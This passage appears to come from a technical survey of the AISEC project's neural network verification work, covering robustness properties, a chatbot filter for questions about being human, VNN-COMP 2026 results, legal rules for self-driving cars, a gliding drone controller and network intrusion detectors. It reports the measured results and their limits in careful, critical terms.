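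The 100% for standard robustness is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. If every score may move by up to 10, the leading class is guaranteed to stay ahead only when it leads the next by more than 20. A network can therefore pass the standard test on every image and the classification test on only 34%.

Strong classification training barely helped, even with the property it was meant to approximate. Its threshold assumes that the outputs are probabilities, so a class with 0.52 must be ahead of all the others. But Marabou couldn't handle the usual conversion to probabilities, so these networks gave scores between −100 and 100. Several classes could therefore exceed 0.52 at once, which may explain the poor result.

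The practical lesson is to choose the property before the training method, because every method favours some property, whether or not the developer has thought about it. Someone who trained for strong classification robustness and then used Marabou to check standard robustness would have got 1% on clothes and 0% on road signs. The choice also affects how well people can understand the guarantee, which was one of AISEC's aims. It is easy to explain that the class stays correct, but few people could say what L = 10 means for a picture of a shoe.

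### Why random sampling misled

A check that needs less computation is to try random images near the original and count how often the property holds. Casadio and colleagues did this and got 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness. For most of the networks, these figures are very different from Marabou's results.

Random changes to an image almost never come near the worst case. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and each weight is either w or −w. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can move every pixel in the harmful direction and shift the score by 784 × 0.1 × w, or 78.4w. Random changes within the same limit mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 1.6w.

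Random samples work just as poorly in training. Adding slightly altered copies of each image to the training data, a method called data augmentation, left the small networks easier to attack than ordinary training did. It helped a much larger, 18-layer network, but less than the other methods did. Casadio and colleagues recommend using PGD attacks to tune the training before running the verifier, because the attacks are much quicker than verification and find many failures that random sampling misses.

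### A filter for "are you a robot?"

AISEC's researchers next tried the method on language. Recent EU legislation requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. Users can ask in many ways, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?", and a chatbot that misses one could put its maker in breach of the law. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) built a filter to recognise such questions, using a public set of 6,800 examples. They built a second filter to recognise medical questions, to help chatbots avoid giving dangerous advice.

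Each filter has two stages. An existing language network, Sentence-BERT, converts the sentence into numbers, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together. A small classifier then takes 30 numbers per sentence and decides whether the sentence is the kind the filter is meant to detect. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 nodes and about 4,200 parameters. The verifier takes boxes in this 30-dimensional space and tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in each box.

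Every point in a box around an image is a possible picture, but nearly all the points between sentences correspond to no sentence. A verifier may therefore prove something about infinitely many points when only one of them, the original sentence, will ever occur. No one can list the sentences in a box, because the conversion from sentences to numbers doesn't work in reverse.

To estimate how many real sentences the boxes contain, Casadio and colleagues generated variations of the original sentences, 144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones. They introduced typing errors, repeated or dropped words, and changed tenses. For the medical questions, they also used Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. They then counted how many fell inside a box.

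The simplest boxes were cubes that extend a distance ε from the original sentence in each of the 30 directions. Others were based on meaning. Each of these was the smallest box around a sentence and several variations of it, with the axes rotated for a closer fit. The table gives the share of generated sentences inside the boxes and the verified shares, first for a classifier with ordinary training and then for one trained on the same kind of box.

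| Boxes | Sentences inside | Verified, ordinary training | Verified, trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 98.22% |
| Robot, cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 1.79% | 18.46% |
| Robot, word changes | 47.67% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| Medical, cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | 99.60% |
| Medical, cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 37.96% | 62.57% |
| Medical, Polyjuice rewrites | 28.74% | 61.57% | 82.24% |

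The smallest cubes have very high verified shares but contain almost no sentence variations. Those for medical questions contain 10 of the 11,209. In 30 dimensions, a cube a tenth as wide has 1/10³⁰ of the volume, so a modest cut in ε leaves very little room for other sentences.

The boxes built from word changes have nearly the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more sentences and are easier to verify, so their shape must matter as well as their size. Presumably they are long in the directions that rephrasing moves a sentence and thin in the others, so they cross into the wrong class less often.

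For the last column, the researchers trained the classifier with PGD inside the boxes, adapting each step's size to the box's width in that direction. This lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Data augmentation did much worse on medical questions, where adding Polyjuice rewrites to the training data cut the verified share for the Polyjuice boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that augmentation generally lowers the verified share, but in their results for robot questions, adding sentences with typing errors raised Marabou's share for the word-change boxes from 11.69% to 13.90%.

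The choice of verifier also affects these figures. The results for the smallest cubes come from ERAN, which uses approximations and so fails to prove some true statements. The rest come from Marabou, which reasons exactly. For the classifier trained on word changes, Marabou verified 45.12% of the matching boxes and ERAN only 10.75%.

### What the filter's guarantee covers

The most encouraging figure, 47.67% of generated sentences inside the word-change boxes, overstates how many sentences have a proof, because it includes boxes that Marabou could not verify. If the verified boxes contain a proportional share of the sentences, a proof covers only about 22% of those generated. The test sentences also came from the same kinds of edits that the researchers used to build the boxes, so questions from real users would probably fall inside them less often.

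A box can also contain sentences that don't belong, which Casadio and colleagues call embedding errors. One of their robot questions was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" The language model Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about being human. If Sentence-BERT places both in the same box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies the second. The researchers therefore propose reporting embedding errors alongside the verified share and the share of sentences inside the boxes.

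Even a perfect result would cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which produces the classifier's input, or the language model that writes the chatbot's replies. If a developer had the filter trigger a fixed answer such as "I am an AI system", the proof would help show that certain questions trigger that answer. The chatbot could still claim to be human elsewhere in the conversation.

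The team's tool ANTONIO produces test problems of this kind for verifiers. Users can change the type of rephrasing, the shape of the boxes and the training method independently, which makes results easier to compare.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Problems from the chatbot study now form a benchmark, safeNLP, in the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 cases within the limit of 20 seconds per case, proving 418 and finding violations in the other 662. The classifiers had already been trained with PGD on boxes, so the remaining difficulty is in the training and the choice of boxes, no longer in the verifier. The violations may matter less than their number suggests, because the point that breaks a specification need not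 correspond to any sentence.

The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which calculates limits on a network's outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, either with a proof or with a violation. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how the difficulty varies:

| Task | Network | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
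| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million parameters, about 150,000 inputs | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The aircraft problems originally took seconds to days each, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 time limit was about two minutes. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, are tiny, yet α,β-CROWN failed to solve more than a third of their cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result needs confirmation,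 because the benchmark's designers warn that it is poor at exposing false proofs, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

Better training has also extended what verifiers can prove. Certified training calculates limits on the network's output over a whole region of inputs during training, instead of testing selected points. One such network for small colour photographs was 83.54% accurate, and α,β-CROWN proved it correct and robust on 66.04% of test images when each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps was 57.19% accurate and was proved correct and robust on 35.49% of images. The image experiment's ε of 0.1 corresponds to about 25 steps, though on much simpler pictures.

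Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, so the results don't show how AISEC's usual verifier compares with the current leaders. The tools also don't always agree. On safeNLP alone, the organisers penalised the tool NeuralSAT for 86 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe involves a network that writes text. Faster verifiers would only partly help, because someone must first specify what a correct reply is. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to language and vision for this reason. Correct behaviour is easier to specify for the car, because the edge of the road can be expressed as a number.

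## Case studies: driving law, a gliding drone and network intrusion detection

Most rules for drivers contain no such number. British law sets manufacturers precise standards for a car's brakes but requires drivers only to show "due care and attention". McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, call the difference between these two bodies of rules the semantic normative gap. A self-driving car's software has to follow the driver's rules too, so someone must first make them precise. This is the "policy-to-property" step in AISEC's plan. The paper credits AISEC's grant, and three of its six authors (McLachlan, Bogani and Schafer) belonged to the project.

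### A rule about signalling

McLachlan and colleagues worked from the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. They wrote out each rule's conditions and exceptions in structured English, turned these into Boolean logic, and drew the result as a flow chart called a Lawmap.

Rule 103 is about signalling. Let A mean that someone is in control of a vehicle, B that they intend to turn, stop or move off, and C that a signal would be misleading. The rule then becomes:

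- If A and B and C, delay the signal.
- If A and B and not C, give a clear signal in plenty of time.

A program can evaluate this easily once it knows whether C is true. But whether a signal is misleading depends on what other drivers would believe. In the paper's example, a driver wants to pull up just past a side road. Signalling early would suggest a turn into that road, so the driver waits to signal until the car has passed it. A program could then check the car's position instead of judging whether the signal is misleading, but this test only works for this road layout.

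"Clear" and "in plenty of time" are just as hard. In the example, the second means enough time for others to adjust their course and speed, with no number of seconds given. The two parts of the rule can also conflict. A driver who passes the side road at 30 mph and brakes evenly to a stop 20 metres beyond it gives the traffic behind about three seconds' notice, and it is unclear from Rule 103 whether that is plenty.

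Even a rule with exact ages and heights can be mistranslated into an equation. One seat-belt rule applies to children who are at least three years old and are either under 14 or under 1.35 metres tall, but the printed equation joins all three conditions with "or". For a two-year-old in a taxi without a child seat, the equations therefore imply both that the child may travel unrestrained and must wear an adult belt. An SMT solver could find this contradiction, but McLachlan and colleagues didn't use one.

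They also spent three weeks around London testing three cars with driver-assistance systems against 23 rules, by their count. Their summary lists 28 requirements, of which the most advanced car, a 2020 BMW, met 15. None of the cars could tell when a signal would mislead. The BMW repeatedly read one 30 mph sign as 80. Speed limits are among the few driving rules that translate directly into an inequality, but even a controller proven never to exceed the limit it receives could have driven at 80 there.

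McLachlan and colleagues conclude that it will be impossible to make self-driving cars strictly obey every current rule. They cite a suggestion that the cars may need to be capable of "strategic rule breaking". If so, "obey the Highway Code" would be the wrong specification even if someone could write it down.

### When legal rules conflict

A second group, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2022), built a tool to advise engineers on the law while they design a vehicle. Their paper, *An Argumentation and Ontology Based Legal Support System for AI Vehicle Design*, starts from the problem that current law is often ambiguous or inconsistent about AI. Schafer is a co-author, and the University of Edinburgh lists the paper as an AISEC output.

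*An Argumentation-Based Legal Reasoning Approach for DL-Ontology* (Yu and Lu, 2022), by two of the same researchers, explains the method in more detail. It starts with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, such as "a driver is sober". Its example is a driverless car that hits someone while its only passenger is drunk. A human driver would have to stay and give first aid if necessary and feasible. It is unclear whether the car inherits this duty. The answer may depend on whether lawmakers treat the duty as a core function of driving.

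If the design treats the passenger as the driver, one rule requires him to get out and help, while another forbids a drunk person to leave the car. Standard ontology software reports an error at such a contradiction and stops. Yu and Lu instead construct an argument for each conclusion and link each legal rule to a principle. If two arguments conflict, the one with the higher-ranked principle wins. If protecting life ranked highest, the passenger would have to get out and help, but a different ranking could keep him in the car. Someone still has to choose the ranking, and Yu and Lu acknowledge that even ranking life above money holds in many contexts but not all.

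The engineer gets a recommendation and the rules and principles behind it. This is probably the closest AISEC's work came to explaining individual decisions. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) develops these explanations further. *A quantitative legal support system for transnational autonomous vehicle design* (2025) applies numerical scores to conflicts between British, French and Japanese traffic rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

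None of these sources connects the legal work to a specification in Vehicle. McLachlan and colleagues produce only equations, flow charts and a probabilistic model of the seat-belt rules, and the Edinburgh tool produces advice about a design. The project's published work therefore has no example of a driving law that became a property of a verified network.

### A drone modelled on a seed

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) is about small drones that could drift on the wind and measure weather or pollution. They are modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, which weighs 314 milligrams but sinks about as slowly as a 0.6-milligram dandelion seed. The requirement in this case study can be written in one line of mathematics. The paper lists no funder, so its connection to AISEC is through Komendantskaya, Casadio and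 Vehicle.

The model represents the drone as a thin plate, 7 centimetres long, that glides in two dimensions without turbulence. Its state consists of two speeds, its rate of rotation, its pitch angle, and its horizontal and vertical positions. Equations for lift, drag and turning forces determine how these change. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass, over a range of less than a millimetre, to pitch its nose up or down.

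Every half second, the network reads the six numbers and sets the centre of mass to make the drone follow a line that descends at 45 degrees. The network has fewer than 100 parameters and learned by imitating 216 decisions that a conventional controller made in nine simulated flights.

With x₅ for the horizontal position and x₆ for the height, the ideal requirement is that from any starting state, after some time t*,

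|x₆ + x₅| ≤ y*,

where y* is the largest acceptable distance from the line. Marabou can't handle the differential equations of flight, and CORA, a tool that can, doesn't support unlimited time. Kessler and colleagues therefore used Vehicle and Marabou to check the controller alone, and CORA to check a limited period of flight.

The researchers wrote five properties in Vehicle. The network's output, f, is the position of the centre of mass as a fraction of the plate's length, and f = 0.187 separates pitching up from pitching down.

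1. If the drone is at least y* above the line, f ≥ 0.187, which pitches it down.
2. If it is at least y* below the line, f ≤ 0.187, which pitches it up.
3. If it is within y* of the line and at an intermediate pitch, f is between 0.184 and 0.19.
4. If it is above the line by no more than y*, moving fast and pitching down quickly, f ≤ 0.187. The training data has no examples of this behaviour.
5. Small changes to a training input change the output only slightly.

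The researchers compared ordinary training with three alternatives. The first was adversarial training, for which they adapted PGD to a network that outputs a quantity instead of a class and added a penalty based on Lipschitz robustness. The other two trained for individual properties, one using DL2 and the other using Gödel logic.

The smallest y* for which property 1 was proved was 46 after ordinary training, 30 with adversarial training or DL2, and 27 with Gödel logic. For property 2 it was 42 with every method. Property 3 failed at every y*, and property 4 succeeded at every y*. Kessler and colleagues judge the proved distances too large to be useful. The paper gives no unit for them, but its starting heights of 1.43 and 4.29 match 10 and 30 centimetres divided by the drone's length of 7 centimetres. If the distances use the same unit, a y* of 30 is about 2 metres.

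Property 1 may hold at 46 only because it almost never applies at that value. The proofs cover only inputs within the range of the training data, where the horizontal position reaches 41.7. If the height in that data never exceeds 4.29, no permitted position is more than about 46 above the line.

### The weaker robustness property

For property 5, Kessler and colleagues wanted Lipschitz robustness. Marabou doesn't support using a network twice in one query, so they put two copies of the network into one file. They also couldn't include the distance between the two inputs in the formula, which a proportional limit requires, so they settled for a fixed limit. If each input changes by at most ε, the output may change by at most L*/ε.

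This is standard robustness, and the limit is very loose. With ε = 0.001 and L* = 0.0001, the output may change by 0.1. With the same numbers, the Lipschitz condition would allow a change of at most 0.0000001, a millionth of that. The table gives the share of training points verified at several settings.

| Largest input change | Permitted output change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
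|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |

Adversarial training helped a little, but the percentages may not measure robustness alone. The printed Vehicle code appears to compare the network's output with the output recorded in the training data, when it should compare it with the network's own output at the unchanged point. That would explain the 3.9% of failures in the first row. The network would have to be extremely steep for a change of 0.0001 in the inputs to move the output by more than 0.1, whereas an error of 0.1 in copying the original controller would be normal.

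### From the controller to the flight

The five properties constrain what the controller does in a given state, but not where the drone goes as a result. To check its path, Kessler and colleagues used CORA, which calculates a region containing every position the drone could reach. They fixed five of the six starting values and varied only the height, from 1.43 to 4.29. The goal was to be within 2 of the line after 20 seconds. The network with adversarial training met this goal and the one with ordinary training didn't, though the researchers note that the first may simply have learned the task better.

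This result is much closer to what an engineer would want than a y* of 30, but it covers far fewer situations. Marabou had to consider every combination within the data's range, including many that a real flight would probably never produce. CORA started from a narrow set of states and followed the flight from there. Even so, the researchers had to simplify the equations and divide the starting heights into smaller intervals, and some calculations took over eight hours. Widening the range of a second starting value made the calculated region grow uncontrollably.

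Nobody has proved that a controller with the five properties keeps the drone near the line. The car's proof included a step like this, showing that the whole system is safe if the controller meets its requirement. The drone study has two separate results, both about a simulated drone.

### Detecting network intrusions

*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) concerns networks that read records of internet connections and classify each as harmless or malicious. The difficulty was that no one can write a complete definition of malicious traffic. Casadio and co-authors Aspinall and Komendantskaya belonged to AISEC. The paper credits EPSRC grant EP/T027037/1, while McLachlan and colleagues give AISEC's number as EP/T026952/1. The grant credited in the paper may be a partner's share of the project, but the researchers'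 membership is stronger evidence of the paper's connection to AISEC.

The usual robustness property makes little sense here, because two attacks with the same purpose can produce very different numbers. Flood and colleagues therefore defined regions by what the numbers mean. The network receives the size, timing, direction and control flags of the first packets in a connection, along with the protocol and the time since the last connection between the same two machines. The researchers sorted these features into three groups:

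- **Related features** help to identify an attack. Rapid repeated connections, for example, are typical of attempts to flood a web server.
- **Bounded features** shouldn't affect the answer within a certain range, such as small differences in the size of a page request.
- **Unknown features** have no specified role, so the network learns their importance from data.

A specification combines such conditions, for instance "a well-formed web connection that repeats at a normal rate is harmless". The researchers examined each counterexample from Marabou and tightened the specification if it described impossible traffic, such as a connection with a negative duration. Some specifications took more than 40 rounds. Ten packets that can each travel in either direction would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, checks. To cut these to 16, the researchers kept only four common patterns of direction, which covered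 about 60% of the malicious training data.

During training, they used PGD to find points inside these regions that the network misclassified, and added these points to the training data. The original data came from CIC IDS 2017, a public collection. They tested the networks on its 2018 successor and on traffic they generated themselves with different connection speeds and page sizes. On the scale below, 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

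| Test | Ordinary training | Training with specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding attacks, 2018 data | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Flooding attacks, generated data | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| SSH password guessing, 2018 data | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FTP password guessing, generated data | 0.49 | 0.89 |

LUCID, a specialised detector too complex for Marabou to verify, scored about 0.54 on both flooding tests. The networks had trained only on flooding attacks, so the password attacks were new to them. But both kinds of attack involve rapid repeated connections, so the improvement shows that the networks can recognise a related attack but is little evidence of how they would handle a wholly unfamiliar one.

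For comparison, Flood and colleagues also trained a network to be robust around each training example, with ε = 0.1, and verified it. It scored only 0.58 on traffic from outside its training collection. Specifications that described the attacks helped far more than this proof of robustness, which had almost no practical benefit.

### How much traffic the proofs cover

These specifications apply to whole regions, so Marabou's result for each is a pass or a fail. The nearest equivalent to a verified share is the percentage of real connections that fall inside regions Marabou verified. For flooding attacks, those regions contained 65.61% of the malicious training data and 82.83% of the malicious test data. For SSH password guessing, they contained 40.94% and 57.44%.

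The specifications for harmless traffic had far lower coverage, including only 2.22% of harmless connections in the flooding test data and 0.12% in the SSH test data. Flood and colleagues consider this encouraging because they aimed only at particular kinds of harmless traffic. But with such low coverage, a proof rules out false alarms for very few connections. The researchers also don't report how many harmless connections fall inside the regions marked malicious, which would matter to the people who investigate alarms.

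Flood and colleagues also used the verifier to search for attack traffic that a detector with ordinary training would miss, allowing only changes that an attacker could realistically make. They found such traffic, and some kinds of change were much more effective than others. Defenders could use these results to improve a detector, although the ranking of changes applies only to the network tested.

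Network size was a manageable obstacle. Checking the specification for harmless web traffic took 41 seconds on a network with 44,000 parameters and about five and a half hours on one with 2.8 million. All eight networks passed. The lack of varied data is harder to overcome, because a detector can do well on a public dataset by learning its quirks. In the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) treats flawed benchmarks and formal guarantees as parts of the same problem.

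### Obstacles and industrial use

The drone had the most precise goal of the three cases but the least useful proofs about its network. Better verifiers would help with the flight equations and the Lipschitz property. They would probably help less with properties 1 and 2, because Marabou could already analyse such a small network and the fault is more likely to be in the training. In intrusion detection, even a partial requirement produced a large improvement because the experts knew which features mattered. A similar approach might suit driving law, where engineers could verify the few rules with measurable conditions and leave the term "misleading" to other methods.

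None of the three cases led to a deployed system. McLachlan and colleagues tested ordinary production cars, whose makers had no part in AISEC's method. The drone flew only in simulation, and the intrusion detectors classified recorded or generated traffic. The University of Southampton describes Vehicle as built, tested and used with industrial partners, but its wording comes largely from the original plan. AISEC's list of outputs includes publications, talks, events and outreach, but no deployments. A company could be using Vehicle privately, but none of these sources names one.
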